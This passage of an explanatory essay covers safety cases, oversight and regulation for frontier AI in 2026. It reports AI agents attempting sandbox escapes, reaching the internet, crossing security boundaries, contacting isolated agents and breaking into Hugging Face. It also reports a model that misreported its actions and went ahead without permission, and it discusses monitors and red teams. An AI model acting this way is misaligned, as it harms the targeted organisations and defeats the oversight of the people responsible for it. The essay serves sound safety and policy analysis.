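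Mowshowitz would most like to add a rule that an attempt counts as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. If a sandbox stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts, a developer who records only successful escapes will record one incident for every 100 attempts. Recording every attempt would also show which routes models try, some of which may be missing from the safety case. But someone still has to recognise an attempt, which is harder when the model's intention isn't obvious from its actions.

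He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that approval doesn't depend on one level of management. Technical staff might know of problems that the people who wrote the safety case never heard about, which would make their judgements more independent than those of three senior managers.

### What OpenAI has put into use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important once employees give the model access to the internet, company messages and code.

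These reviews combine both kinds of evidence, but the post is less definite about who checks them. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because this review may not take place, an assurer can't give it much weight.

OpenAI also uses its strongest models as a red team. They try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI's agents had done all three by the time of the Hugging Face attack, so these are now listed failures, but a red team can still find new ways to cause them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the red team found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. Finding no flaws would be less informative,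 because the models might not have tried their best.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in response to the September escape. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own shutdown mechanism. If OpenAI measured the 35 seconds in realistic drills, the figure is good outcome evidence for how quickly it can stop models after an order. The total delay also includes the time people take to notice a problem and decide to act.

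Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, which addresses part of that delay. This probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to an alert beforehand but let the run continue. Preventing that mistake would have required a rule about who may decide to continue a run, or a better understanding of what the alert meant.

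Test results have also stopped a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to the company's head of safety systems, whom Mowshowitz quotes from the Wall Street Journal, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI based the decision on outcome evidence, regardless of the process that had produced the model, but it already knew how to measure both kinds of problem.

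### Who checks the developer?

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in February 2026, and the company publishes risk reports under it. One report disclosed that Anthropic had to go back to an earlier point in training its Mythos model because of a serious alignment mistake, according to thezvi. The disclosure is process evidence that staff found a problem and acted on it. The claim that the retrained model is safe is separate and has to rest on tests of that model. An assurer would also want to know how many times Anthropic had gone back.

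In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported finding weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company's own checks had missed. The reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In the same month, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. But Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that employees should not share details of model architectures, because Anthropic considers the risk of a leak too high. A model's architecture may determine how much of its reasoning appears in writing, so METR might be unable to check a safety case that relies on reading that reasoning.

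The same article describes a dispute that affects how much weight dissents deserve. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. The three had warned colleagues about new architectures that could make models harder to understand. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it denied firing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute that account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

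Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to object. If so, a lack of recorded dissent in a safety case is weaker evidence that nobody saw a problem. An assurer could look for signs that objections are welcome, such as past decisions that changed because an employee objected, where that employee still worked there a year later.

### What twelve companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies to find out what developers commit to in writing. The graders, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion and supported the scores with quotations from its framework.

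Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that adopts the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
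| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve more on governance than in any other area by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies in other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. If developers copy what is easiest to copy, their scores will rise mainly because they have more process evidence.

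One criterion is whether a company commits to finding previously unknown risks, for instance by open-ended red-teaming. Most companies scored close to zero. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have no process for noticing threats outside them. So most of these companies had not committed to the search that a safety case needs when nobody can list every failure.

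Assurance processes, which include safety cases, are part of treating risks. Stelling and colleagues define them as processes that provide positive evidence of safety when security and safeguards against misuse aren't enough. A developer would need such evidence to address the risk of loss of control, where a model acts beyond its operators' ability to stop it. For that risk, companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take.

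All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining measurable conditions. A safety case can't show that a system meets such an objective until someone defines those words.

The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether staff keep it. They date from 2025, before OpenAI's guidelines and the third version of Anthropic's policy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded companies on a wider range of safety work. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and its varied work with outside testers.

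That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute may have been right that OpenAI assessed risks better than its competitors. But a company can rank first and still assess risks inadequately if its competitors do worse.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The provider gives this framework to the EU AI Office, which can compare the documented process with those criteria.

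California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal use of models as well as their products. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law does not require developers to demonstrate that their models stay below a set maximum probability of catastrophe.

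California's approach can penalise a company for being precise. Suppose one developer promises to pause training if a test shows a certain capability, and another promises to "consider" pausing "as appropriate". If both find the capability and continue training, the first has broken its promise, but the second probably hasn't. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used such discretionary language for important decisions, including pauses. However, publishing a framework lets customers, journalists and legislators see vague wording, which may put some pressure on companies to be more precise.

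OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices match these requirements. It applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which also contains practices that go beyond the law. It covers released models and some models in internal use, but the internal models only for the risk that they will get around human oversight. A model that is still in training may not be covered at all. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety case for training covers a danger that a compliance document may omit.

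Some proposals would add independent checks to the documents. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, also backed two California bills on independent assessment and AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. An auditor can confirm that a company did what its framework describes. To judge whether the framework keeps risk low enough, the auditor would also need a stated risk limit and evidence about outcomes.

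### Why regulators ask for management

In 2003, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described three points at which a government can regulate a firm. It can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney. It can limit results, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can require the firm to find its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records, which Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation.

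They argued that this last approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one technology to fit them all and where results are hard to measure. In food safety, for example, inspectors can't test every meal, and a cannery has different hazards from a slaughterhouse, so regulators have each firm work out where its food could become contaminated and control those points.

Frontier AI meets both conditions. Developers change their methods too quickly for a regulator to prescribe them, and nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But if regulators can't measure the outcome, they can't easily tell whether the management they require is reducing the risk. Food regulators can count cases of food poisoning and tighten the rules if the number rises. The closest equivalent for AI is a count of near misses, which is another reason to record attempts that safeguards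 block. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Regulators could learn a lot from such reports if every developer had to report in the same way.

Firms can also comply on paper by writing the plan and filing the records without changing how they work. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in an October 2026 essay that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blamed OpenAI's culture, as he thought the company moved from launch to launch with too little room for care, and that he didn't expect new rules to be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices.

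Robinson's account is only one person's view, but he was well placed to compare the reports with the work behind them. His account also fits the suggestion that aviation's software standard works partly because of the safety culture around it. Inspectors could check for paper compliance by tracing a few decisions back to their evidence. If a company's safety reviews have never delayed a launch or changed a model, either its models have all been very good or the reviews don't affect what it does.

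### A standards body for frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The body is modelled on the organisation through which US brokers and investment firms regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises that organisation. The AI companies, however, planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

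Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up an AI safety organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of the report, describes four planned functions. SAFA would support outside tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Only the tests would produce new evidence about what a model does, and the founders hadn't decided whether SAFA would run any itself. A centre in the US Department of Commerce already tests some models, but some of the planners thought it had too few resources.

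They also hadn't settled who would have to take part, and they didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of openly available models. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would become a barrier to competitors who had no say in writing them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create such groups mainly to respond to public concern.

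SAFA could still be useful if it defines what counts as good evidence. OpenAI wrote that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). For example, a standard could require every developer to report how many tests a model recognised as tests, how many planted failures a monitor caught, and who had access to what during an audit. An assurer could then compare two companies' clean results, which is very difficult when each company chooses its own tests.

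By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed a more demanding rule for such standards, under which a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set capability level. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The rule comes closer to certifying a result than the laws in Europe and California do. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

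To decide when a model has reached a level, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on for N pieces, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Perplexity can only trigger the safety requirement, since predicting text well doesn't make a model safe or dangerous.

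OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. For instance, a test of text prediction might not have revealed how persistent OpenAI's long-running model was. OpenAI has published its own models' scores to help create a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.
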